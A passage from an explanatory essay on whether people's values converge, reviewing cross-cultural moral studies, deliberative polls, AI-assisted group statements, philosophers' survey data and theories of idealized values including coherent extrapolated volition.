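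When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent exceptions. One anthropologist reported that the !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting and that their heroes are healers. Another reported that Pashtun families in northern Pakistan encourage children to steal, as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as one rule overriding another, for example when people admire a thief's courage. This interpretation is plausible for theft, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute almost any exception to a competing rule.

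Even if people everywhere approve of all seven kinds of conduct, they can still disagree about a lot. The rules about family and group favor one's own relatives and one's own side. Curry and colleagues counted going to war for one's group as an example, and two peoples at war with each other can both follow that rule. The rules are also very broad. Societies varied in who could own things and in what they could own, which sometimes included other people, so a slaveholder and an abolitionist might both say they respect property. None of the seven rules covers sexual conduct, the subject on which countries differ most in surveys. The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a published comment on the study, doubted that a theory about cooperation could explain sexual morality at all.

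People who share all seven rules may also rank them differently, and there are 5,040 possible rankings. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before group and others group before family, and that in some the duty to take revenge outweighed the wish for solidarity. They could not measure these differences because they had recorded only whether a rule was present. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, gives an example from within a single tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict, a disagreement that more facts about the theft would not have settled.

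The supplement to Curry and colleagues' study lists an earlier comparison of India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia, which found general agreement about the relative seriousness of different offences.

Self-interest may explain part of the disagreement about how to apply a shared rule. Two other commentators, Smith and Kurzban, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to the work, while the other preferred equal shares as fairer. Both players knew who had done what, so they did not disagree about the facts. But if each would have given the opposite answer in the other's position, their disagreement is weak evidence about their considered views of fairness.

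### Blame for accidents

People can agree that an outcome is terrible and still disagree about whether the person who caused it deserves blame. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, read short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

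In the stories, someone hit another person, poisoned a village well, took someone else's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate, and in others it was an accident, as when the person mistook the bag for their own. Other versions left out the intention but gave the person a reason to do it or a reason not to. Participants judged on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the person should be punished or rewarded, and what others would think of the person.

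Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgment one point more severe were about five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not statistically significant overall in Yasawa (Fiji) or among the Himba of Namibia. In the stories about theft and poisoning, intentions made a large difference to judgments in Los Angeles but little or none among the Yasawans, the Himba and the Hadza of Tanzania.

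The ten societies agreed more about some excuses. In almost all of them, people largely excused someone who hit an attacker in self-defence, or who hit a person to get at a bucket and put out a fire. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people were also much more lenient when the person who did the hitting was mentally ill or had mistaken a playful fight for a real one, but in Yasawa these factors made no difference. People in all ten societies did not excuse a man who hit someone weak in the sincere belief that it was right to toughen him up.

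Taken at face value, the answers show that some of these societies disagree about how far blame depends on intention. More facts would not resolve this, because participants already knew from the stories whether the act was an accident. But people who disagree about blame may still want the same outcomes. Overall, participants judged poisoning the well more severely than any other act, and both those who would punish an accidental poisoner and those who would forgive one presumably want clean water.

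The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the answers can be compared in this way. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, published by Cognition and Culture, he points out that the Yasawans gave similarly mild judgments of all the acts in the first set of stories. They may have thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft in the story also took place between strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know one another. Barrett replied that differences in how people interpreted the stories might account for "some, much, or all" of the variation.

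Sperber's explanation does not fit all the Yasawan answers, because the Yasawans did distinguish self-defence from an unprovoked attack. Researchers have reported norms in that part of the Pacific against speculating about why other people act as they do, and these norms may explain why the Yasawans avoided judging intentions. People who follow such a norm might care about intentions as much as anyone but think it wrong, or impossible, to guess at them.

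### The Hopi and the culture of honour

The philosopher Richard Brandt did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona to find out whether people with the same factual beliefs could differ in their moral judgments. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he reported that Hopi children tied strings to birds and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Hopi adults did not object, although many white Americans would have called it cruel. Brandt looked for a belief that could explain the difference, such as the belief that animals feel no pain, but found none. He concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes.

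Some kinds of violence are more common among non-Hispanic whites in the American South than in the North. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attribute this to a "culture of honor" in which a man may respond harshly even to a minor insult. Many early settlers in the South came from herding communities, in Scotland for example. A herder's animals were easy to steal, so it helped to have a reputation for violent revenge.

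In one experiment, Cohen and Nisbett sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. Employers in the South and West gave more sympathetic and helpful replies than employers in the North. When the applicant had stolen cars instead, region made little difference, so southern employers were not simply more forgiving of criminals.

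The employers all had the same information about the killing, but they may have differed in their beliefs about what happens to a man who ignores such an insult. If southerners approve of retaliation only because they think it prevents worse trouble, evidence that it does not could change their minds. The norm began as a way of protecting herds, but people who no longer keep animals may have come to value honour for its own sake.

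### Can fieldwork show that people's values differ?

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argue that the culture of honour is a plausible example of a disagreement that would persist in ideal conditions. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two groups judge the same act differently.
2. They do not disagree about any fact that could explain the difference.
3. Neither group's judgment results from bias, faulty reasoning or another shortcoming.
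4. So the disagreement would persist in ideal conditions.

Doris and Plakias use this conclusion to argue against moral realism, the view that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks. Their argument assumes that people in ideal conditions would agree about such truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology* mentions realists who reject that assumption. Whoever is right about realism, a disagreement that persisted in ideal conditions would limit how far considered values overlap.

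Michele Moody-Adams, another philosopher, challenges the first two premises. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), she argues that the meaning of an act depends on how the people involved understand the situation, so an outsider cannot be sure that two groups are judging the same act. On this view, no field study can establish that the groups agree on the facts. Brandt could ask whether birds feel pain, but he could not check everything his informants believed about birds, children and play. Anthropologists sometimes reach opposite conclusions about the same people. Alfano and colleagues quote one who wrote that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt and favour, and another who wrote that they feel no moral obligation to return a gift.

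Moody-Adams's objection is a good reason for caution about any single study, but it applies equally to the claim that moral disagreements come from different beliefs about the facts. If fieldwork cannot show that two groups agree about the facts, it also cannot show that a factual difference explains their disagreement. Her standard may also be too high, because each factual explanation an interviewer rules out makes a difference in values more likely, even if never certain.

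Moody-Adams also stresses that cultures are not unified or clearly bounded. Smyth replies that this hardly matters, because the argument needs only disagreement between people, not between whole cultures. In surveys, most differences in values are among people in the same country, which supports him on this point.

Other critics reject the third premise. The philosopher David Brink counts insufficient systematic reflection as a shortcoming, and Cohen and Nisbett had no evidence that people in the South or the North had examined their views about honour. Doris and Plakias's tentative conclusion may therefore apply only to people's first answers. The objection applies less to disagreements among moral philosophers, such as those between egalitarians and libertarians, because philosophers have spent years reflecting. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no settled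 account of what competent reflection involves or whether emotional influence counts as a distortion.

C. D. Meyers has argued that people in such disputes share the same moral values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame dissertation, rejects this defence of realism. Even if northerners and southerners share the same values, they may weigh them differently, as Nora and Paul do.

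### Duties to foreigners

Scott Alexander argues in *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental*, a 2018 post on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that political opponents share more values than they often suspect. His first example is the hijackers of September 11, 2001, who may have shared all his values. If he had believed what they believed about God, the West and the effects of a spectacular attack, he might have thought it right to do what they did.

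Alexander then considers a harder case, in which people state their values openly. Some say on principle that their government should not spend money on foreigners, even if foreign aid worked perfectly. Others say that foreigners should count exactly as much as fellow citizens. It looks as if no amount of information would settle this disagreement.

He answers that almost nobody follows either principle consistently. He has never heard people who call for equal treatment seriously propose moving most of the budget of Medicaid, the American health programme for the poor, to clinics in Africa, where the money would do more good. He also heard no one complain when the American government helped Japan after the 2011 tsunami. In his view, nearly everyone feels some concern for all human beings and some special concern for those close to them, and then turns one of these feelings into a principle.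 For example, two men might both care most about their wives and give a little to Africa, but one concludes that everyone matters equally and the other that we should put those closest to us first.

Alexander grants that a difference of degree is still a difference in values. His argument therefore supports a shared list of values more than shared weights, and how much a country spends on aid depends on the weights. His evidence is also mostly anecdotal, and people who fail to live up to a principle may still endorse it after careful thought. Reflection could even move the two husbands further apart, although they began with the same feelings and behaviour. If each tried to make his views consistent, one might give much more to strangers and the other might stop giving.

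He accepts that some differences are probably fundamental, but these do not follow party lines. He and a former girlfriend agreed on almost every political question but not on whether it is good to create additional happy people. They debated it about a dozen times without coming any closer to agreeing. He also has no objection in principle to the extinction of obscure species, a view that horrifies some environmentalists who agree with him about every policy actually in dispute.

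### How much disagreement comes from beliefs?

According to Smyth, Richard Boyd believed that almost all disagreement about ordinary moral issues would disappear if people agreed about non-moral matters. This was a prediction about what careful philosophical examination would reveal, not a measurement.

Smyth thinks the true share is low because people often adopt a moral view first and find facts to support it afterwards. For example, supporters of the death penalty may say it deters murder, but Smyth expects that most would still support it if they learned it did not, because they think the worst criminals deserve to die. He cites research suggesting that such retributive feelings largely explain support for the death penalty.

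The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that the great majority of moral judgments come from intuition, not from reasoning about facts. Smyth assumes for illustration that 75 per cent of moral beliefs arise this way and that the other 25 per cent rest mainly on factual beliefs. The chance that two people's opposing moral beliefs both rest on factual beliefs is then 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent, so Smyth concludes that differences in factual belief can definitively explain only that share of moral disagreements.

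The 6 per cent is calculated entirely from the assumed 75 per cent, not measured. It is also a minimum, because in another 37.5 per cent of pairs, one person's moral belief rests on factual beliefs and the other's does not. Correcting a factual mistake by the first person would sometimes end the disagreement, as Smyth acknowledges, so his assumption is compatible with any share from 6 to 44 per cent. If half of moral beliefs rested on factual ones, the range would be 25 to 75 per cent. The calculation also treats people who disagree as if they were paired at random, although they may be more likely than other pairs to have different factual beliefs.

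No one has yet used data to estimate how much moral disagreement is radical, meaning that it isn't due to shortcomings in how people form their judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that any confident estimate may be premature, because philosophers have not agreed on which influences on people's judgments count as shortcomings.

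## Does reflection or discussion bring people closer together?

Discussion can bring opposing groups closer, especially on the questions that divide them most, but it doesn't reliably make two individuals more likely to choose the same thing. People who think alone for an extra minute mostly give the same answers as people who don't. Philosophers who have thought about ethics for years still disagree about its basic principles. Most of this evidence concerns policies, puzzle cases and theories, so it is only indirect evidence about what people value for its own sake.

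### What would count as coming closer

Researchers can test the effect of reflection by questioning people before and after they reflect, and questioning a control group at the same two times. Without the control group, they could mistake the effect of recent news, or random error in people's answers, for the effect of reflection. They can also encourage a randomly chosen half of the participants to reflect, then compare the two halves' answers.

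Discussion can close the gap between groups without making individuals more likely to agree overall, so the result depends on which of the two a study measures. Suppose 80 per cent of one party and 20 per cent of another, equally large party support a new tax. After a discussion, half of each party supports it. The gap between the parties has shrunk from 60 points to zero, and two people from different parties now agree 50 per cent of the time instead of 32. But two members of the same party also agree only 50 per cent of the time, instead of 68. Two people drawn at random from the whole population still agree half the time.

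People can also come to agree about how the options relate to one another while still choosing different ones, which needs a separate measure.

### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll begins with a questionnaire for a random sample of the public. The organisers then bring the sample together, usually for a long weekend, and hand out briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with different views checks these materials beforehand. Participants discuss the proposals in small, randomly assigned groups, with moderators who don't share their own opinions. Each group also agrees on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another. Participants never vote or try to reach a joint decision. At the end, they answer the original questionnaire again, in confidence.

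America in One Room was a deliberative poll of 526 registered voters, who met in Dallas for four days in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group of 844 voters who did not attend. Both groups rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 proposals as extremely polarised, meaning that most Democrats with an opinion were on one side and most Republicans with an opinion were on the other, and at least 15 per cent of each party gave the most extreme answer on its own side. The table shows the parties' average ratings of six of these proposals before and after the event.

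| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 1.9 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 5.7 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
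| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

Fishkin and colleagues report that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 polarised proposals, and that on 20 the change was significant compared with the control group's. The average gap fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, so about three quarters of it remained. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals.

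The parties did not usually meet in the middle. On refugees, both moved towards admitting more, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. Both turned against the savings bond, Democrats more sharply. These parallel shifts suggest that members of both parties were responding to the same arguments or experiences. Many participants, for example, had relatives or acquaintances in the country illegally, whose situations came up in the discussions.

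After the weekend, individual participants agreed with each other more on some proposals and less on others. Support for the savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent among Democrats and from 15 to 5 per cent among Republicans. Assuming equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, the chance that two randomly chosen participants agreed about the bond rose from 53 to 77 per cent. Republican support for repealing the Affordable Care Act fell from 69 to 48 per cent. This brought Republicans closer to the Democrats but divided them more among themselves, and the chance that two of them agreed fell from 57 to 50 per cent.

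Participants who had given the most extreme answers became more moderate, on average, on all 26 proposals. Some of this was bound to happen, because someone who has answered 10, the top of the scale, can only stay there or go down. But people in the control group with equally extreme views moved significantly less.

None of these results shows that anyone's intrinsic values changed. Some Democrats became concerned about the cost of their party's proposals, or about imposing a single minimum wage on very different regions. They may have cared about the same things as before but learned more about how to achieve them. Still, information alone does not seem to be enough to change opinions, since Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only information changed theirs little or not at all.

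Group pressure could also produce agreement that people do not privately share. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to make people more extreme when they hear mostly arguments for their own side and compare themselves with like-minded friends. Deliberative polls use balanced materials and mixed groups to counter one-sided argument, and confidential answers to counter social comparison. More than 90 per cent of the participants in Dallas strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Still, after four days of being courteous to their opponents, people may want to sound reasonable on the final questionnaire.

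The reflection was also brief. If each of the five subjects had one small-group session and one session with experts, participants spent about three hours on each subject, or 20 minutes per proposal. Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects later faded, although participants' voting intentions still differed from the control group's more than a year later. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching summary of the project, people went back to their old views. If that happened because they returned to like-minded friends and one-sided news, their answers at the end of the weekend may still be a better guide to their considered judgments than their later ones.

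### Agreeing on how the options line up

Suppose a town has to choose between coal, gas and wind power. Coal is the cheapest and dirtiest, wind is the most expensive and cleanest, and gas is in between. A person's ranking is single-peaked along the line from coal to gas to wind if they like each option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Someone who likes coal or wind best must then put gas second, while someone who likes gas best can put either of the others second. The only rankings that aren't single-peaked are the two that put gas last.

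When rankings break the pattern, majority voting can go round in circles. Suppose the voters divide into three equal groups:

- coal first, gas second, wind last;
- gas first, wind second, coal last;
- wind first, coal second, gas last.

Suppose two thirds of voters prefer coal to gas, two thirds prefer gas to wind, and two thirds prefer wind to coal. Every option then loses to another. This cannot happen if everyone's ranking is single-peaked along the same line, meaning that each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. But voters with single-peaked rankings can still disagree sharply, with half wanting coal and half wanting wind.

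*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether deliberation brings people's rankings closer to being single-peaked. It measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along any one line. If everyone ranks three options without ties, this share is always at least two thirds, because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of people, and placing that option in the middle of the line makes everyone else's ranking single-peaked. The minimum falls to a third with four options and to two fifteenths with five.

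The data came from nine deliberative polls in Texas, New Haven, Australia and Britain, which covered 13 sets of options. The share rose by 10 percentage points on average, and by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas utilities should supply electricity. It hardly changed on three prominent issues: the British monarchy, an Australian republic and New Haven's airport.

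After deliberation, the chance that two participants shared a first choice was about 5 percentage points lower on average, and it rose on only four of the 13 sets. SWEPCO, a Texas utility, asked participants to rank conservation, fossil-fuel plants, wind or solar power, and buying electricity from elsewhere. Before deliberation, 69 per cent of those with a first choice picked wind or solar. Afterwards, 51 per cent picked conservation and 29 per cent picked wind or solar. The chance that two people shared a first choice fell from 52 to 37 per cent, while the share of single-peaked rankings rose from 41 to 56 per cent.

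Some of this change may reflect people making up their minds. Before deliberation, only 149 of SWEPCO's 232 participants had a first choice that the researchers could count, compared with 224 afterwards. Newly decided people could have lowered the agreement on first choices even if nobody else changed their mind. Ties can also prevent a ranking from being single-peaked, so the share of single-peaked rankings can rise when people stop being indifferent between options.

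Learning seems to have contributed too. Where List and colleagues had tested participants' factual knowledge, the share rose by 15 percentage points among those who knew most at the end and by 5 among the rest. In New Haven, half the participants first discussed the airport, and the other half started with how towns should share tax revenue. Rankings of the revenue options became more aligned mainly around the time each half discussed them. This timing makes it unlikely that reading or conversations before the event caused the change.

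People who see a choice as a trade-off between cost and clean air agree about what is at stake and roughly how each option performs. They can still weigh the two as differently as Ruth and Daniel, the executors, weighed freedom and family. Some people with single-peaked rankings may not even share a view of what is at stake, because people can acquire such rankings by copying politicians they trust.

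### Group statements written with AI

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses AI to help groups find statements their members can endorse. Participants first write their opinions. One language model then drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly participants would endorse them. Participants criticise a draft, and the system revises it.

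*Habermolt* (2026) describes a large-scale British study in which participants rated the system's statements above those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements, and that the system took account of dissenting opinions instead of siding with the majority. The preference is modest, and it doesn't measure how far people's views moved.

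Endorsing a shared statement is weak evidence of shared values if the statement is vague. Nora and Paul, who disagreed about assisted dying, could both endorse "The law should protect vulnerable patients and respect free choices". Nora might still vote against an assisted dying law and Paul for it, because the statement does not specify how many free choices outweigh one death under pressure. Agreement on a specific number would be much better evidence. A system that searches for widely acceptable wording can also increase endorsement from one draft to the next without changing anyone's mind. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to ask each participant, before and after, what they would choose when the values conflict.

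Participants who use the Habermas Machine may not be well informed. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine provides no information and is meant for people who are already informed. In a deliberative poll, by contrast, participants can question experts before they give their final answers.

Critics have also questioned whether a group should aim at consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a 2025 argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free exchange of reasons that Habermas had in mind. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) allows common ground to include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. A researcher could learn more about overlap from such a statement than from one that records only agreement, because it shows where agreement stops. Pol.is, an older online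 system, likewise uses votes to map participants' disagreements instead of reducing them to one text.

*Habermolt* proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would allow many more people to take part, because participants in existing systems have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. But the people represented might not have reflected at all, so agreement among their representatives would be evidence about their considered values only if the representatives could predict how those people would have changed their minds.

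### Thinking longer alone

People can also reflect alone, with no one to persuade or please. Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (*On Second Thought*, 2021) tested whether extra thought changes people's verdicts on philosophers' puzzle cases. In one case, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that has been broken for days but happens to be right. Most philosophers think Wanda does not know what time it is, while other people are divided. Other cases concerned whether someone can know a fact without believing it, and whom a name refers to.

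The researchers encouraged reflection in four ways. They made one group wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, promised another group double pay for a correct answer, and told a third group that they would have to explain their reasoning. A fourth group solved a mathematical puzzle first, to get them thinking analytically. A control group read the case and answered.

Extra thought changed almost nothing about how people answered in five experiments with more than 1,800 people. Only two of the 18 comparisons with a control group showed signs of a difference, and in both, participants moved away from the philosophers' usual verdict. People who chose to take longer, or who said they enjoyed analytical thinking, did not answer differently on average either. If the proportions answering yes and no stay the same, two people picked at random are as likely to agree as before, so the extra thought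 did not reduce disagreement.

Reflection may change people's values more than their verdicts about clocks and names, as Maio and Olson's study suggests. Kneer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people made different moral assessments when asked for their most "rational, objective" judgment. Another study they cite concluded that reflection can undermine the impulse to cooperate. These studies suggest that reflection can change moral judgments, but the changes don't necessarily bring people closer to agreement.

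A minute is also a short time to reflect. Some philosophers would count a judgment as reflective only after a long conversation in which someone varies the example, draws out implications and suggests other interpretations. Kneer and colleagues accept that they did not test this kind of reflection and that it might change people's verdicts.

### Philosophers' views

Professional philosophers have spent years discussing their views with one another. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 academic philosophers to answer questions about their views for the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023).

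One question was which general theory of ethics they favoured. Consequentialists judge acts by their results. Deontologists hold that some duties bind us even when breaking them would have better results. Virtue ethicists start from the character of a good person. Another question was about an imaginary "experience machine", which would give people whatever experiences they wanted while they lay connected to it. Someone who cared only about the quality of their experiences would have every reason to enter.

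The table also shows how often two philosophers who each picked one of the listed answers would agree.

| Question | Answers (percentage of philosophers) | Chance that two agree | Chance if answers were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of ethics | Virtue ethics 25, consequentialism 21, deontology 20 | 34% | 33% |
| Eating animals and animal products | Both permissible 48, only products permissible 27, neither permissible 18 | 39% | 33% |
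| What makes a life go well | A list of objective goods 50, satisfied desires 15, good experiences 10 | 50% | 33% |
| Choosing immortality | Yes 45, no 41 | 50% | 50% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible 75, permissible 18 | 69% | 50% |
| Entering the experience machine | No 77, yes 13 | 75% | 50% |
| First-trimester abortion | Permissible 82, impermissible 13 | 76% | 50% |

Philosophers agree about the theory of ethics only slightly more often than they would if the three theories were equally common. They agree much more often about capital punishment, abortion and the experience machine, so people with different theories must often reach the same verdict. They may also disagree less about values than their disagreement about theories suggests. Two philosophers can both care about people's welfare, keeping promises and being honest, but disagree about which of these explains the others.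 About 15 per cent of respondents combined several of the theories.

The experience machine is closer to a direct question about intrinsic value. Most philosophers would refuse to enter, which suggests they care about more than having good experiences. But they may care about different things beyond that, since one might refuse in order to know the truth and another to stay with family.

Philosophers who answered the PhilPapers Survey in both 2009 and 2020 did not move closer together on ethical theory. Among those who chose a single theory, the chance that two of them chose the same one was 35 per cent in 2009 and 34 per cent in 2020. Individuals may have changed their minds in ways that cancelled out, but that would not be convergence either.

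Philosophers may have been unusual before they began to reflect. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78 per cent believe in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers, and Bourget and Chalmers cannot tell whether believers are drawn to the subject or studying it leads people to believe. Philosophy as a whole may likewise attract people with similar politics, in which case their agreement about capital punishment may owe little to reflection. It may also attract people who enjoy arguing, who may disagree about theories more than other people would after reflecting. Most respondents also worked in English-speaking countries and in the same analytic tradition, so the survey is weak evidence about whether reflection would unite people from very different cultures.

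Only 23 per cent of those invited completed the survey. When Bourget and Chalmers adjusted the results for gender and field of specialisation, support for each ethical theory changed by at most about 2 percentage points. They could not correct for every difference between people who answered and people who did not.

Philosophers also have a professional reason to disagree, because objecting to someone else's view is one way to give an article something new to say. The survey was anonymous by default, so respondents did not have to defend their published positions in public. But someone who has argued for a theory for 20 years may find it hard to give up, even in private. Rewards for disagreement could explain why philosophers remain divided about theories they write about, but are less likely to explain their disagreement about immortality, which few specialise in.

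### Order effects among philosophers

Long reflection does not seem to make philosophers' judgments more stable than other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) showed philosophers and two comparison groups moral cases in different orders. The order affected all three groups' judgments about equally, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Their principles therefore depended partly on where they started, and Rawls allowed that a person's reflective equilibrium might too.

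*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015) compared philosophers with other academics. Both groups were equally prone to order effects and to giving different answers when the wording of a problem changed. Making them wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case did not reduce these effects. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, reports that the order of cases influences specialists in moral philosophy as much as anyone else, and that later studies have confirmed this finding.

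The PhilPapers Survey found a large effect of this kind in answers to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Among philosophers who gave a definite answer to the trolley problem, 89 per cent of those who saw it first would divert the trolley, compared with 78 per cent of those who saw the footbridge version first. One published table reverses these figures, but the text and a more detailed table support the direction given here.

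The order effect may also explain an apparent change of mind among philosophers who took both surveys. They were less willing to divert the trolley in 2020 than in 2009, their largest shift on any question. But the footbridge question was new in 2020, so some of them may have answered differently only because they had just read it.

The order in which philosophers see questions can affect their answers. This is a good reason to doubt that their verdicts are settled, but it explains little of the disagreement between them. Two philosophers who saw the trolley and footbridge questions in the same order would agree about diverting the trolley 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72 per cent for two who saw them in different orders.

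## Would fully informed and rational people value the same things?

Nobody has shown that fully informed and rational people would value the same things. The philosopher Michael Smith, who gave one of the best-known arguments that they would, now calls that argument a failure and defends a narrower one. His critics have good reasons to think that rational people could value very different things, but those reasons don't establish how much actual people would differ.

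### Versions of the ideal self

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives examples of what an idealisation, or imagined improvement of a person, might correct. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no feelings. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Francene would rather holiday in New York than San Francisco, San Francisco than Los Angeles, and Los Angeles than New York. Alfred only needs to learn that his puppy is a robot, but for Harriet and Francene, a theory has to specify which of their conflicting preferences should give way.

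In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts. Someone who wants to be a doctor only to please their parents might lose the desire after dwelling on where it came from and what the work is like. Peter Railton instead asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for the person as they are. Two people's desires could pass either test and still differ.

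Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that all fully rational people would have the same desires. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) explains what Smith meant by "fully rational". Such people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly. They also imagine their options adequately, are not depressed or apathetic, and try to make their desires coherent. Smith did not require them to reach any particular conclusion, so his claim that they would have the same desires is not true by definition.

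*Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes the problem that Smith hoped to solve. Moral statements seem to be objective and to move people to act, but what moves people depends on their own desires. If every fully rational person would have the same desires, moral statements could be both objective and motivating.

### What they would have to agree on

Sobel points out that Smith's convergence requires rational people to have the same kind of desire, but not to want the same outcome. Two people dividing a cake want the same outcome if both want the same person to have the larger slice, but if each wants it for themselves, they share only a kind of desire. If all rational people wanted only their own pleasure, Smith would count that as convergence, although they could still fight over the cake. So even if Smith were right, rational people might have opposed aims.

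Whether people share a desire also depends on how precisely we describe it. Two people may both want to listen to music or, more specifically, to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud. Sobel notes that almost any two people agree if the description is vague enough. All rational people may want to live a good life, but that tells us very little about their values.

Smith accepted that rational people would still have different tastes. If one person prefers beer and another wine, they can still agree that each should drink what they like. The philosopher Allan Gibbard distinguishes tastes from ideals. His dislike of spinach is a taste, since he would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, but his opposition to cruelty is an ideal, since he wants not to be cruel even if he one day wants to be. Smith's convergence requires rational people to agree on which of their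 preferences are only tastes and to share all their ideals. Sobel argues that this includes personal ideals, such as that of someone who wants to dress fashionably even when they don't feel like it, but doesn't think anyone else must.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal for what an extremely powerful AI should do on humanity's behalf, and it requires much less agreement than Smith's theory. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. For harder questions, Yudkowsky imagines what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further in each other's company. The AI would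 act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky names three features that make a person's extrapolated wishes less reliable as a guide:

- **Spread** is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present Fred, who might accept it at once or find it incomprehensible.

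Coherence, Yudkowsky's term for agreement among extrapolated wishes, depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference in 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60 per cent. The overlap coefficient does not measure how strongly people hold their views. Yudkowsky gives no formula for coherence, so it cannot yet serve as a measure.

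The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would probably justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but might not justify encouraging them to fill their lives with it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down. Within days of writing these rules about agreement, Yudkowsky decided that they might not belong in the AI's initial design, because they could make that design too hard to replace with a better one.

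Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that everyone would turn out to share a single moral theory. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, also expects some people's extrapolated wishes to differ. If nearly everyone wanted not to be killed by an AI that makes paperclips, but people disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and not interfere with the toppings. If the extrapolation found no agreement even about being killed, the article treats that as a sign that the programmers had probably chosen a bad way to extrapolate. This is a sensible check on the method, but it means the method could not provide independent evidence that people agree on such basic matters.

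### The argument from the concept of a reason

Smith argued that the very idea of a reason for action requires rational people to agree. His argument can be put in four steps:

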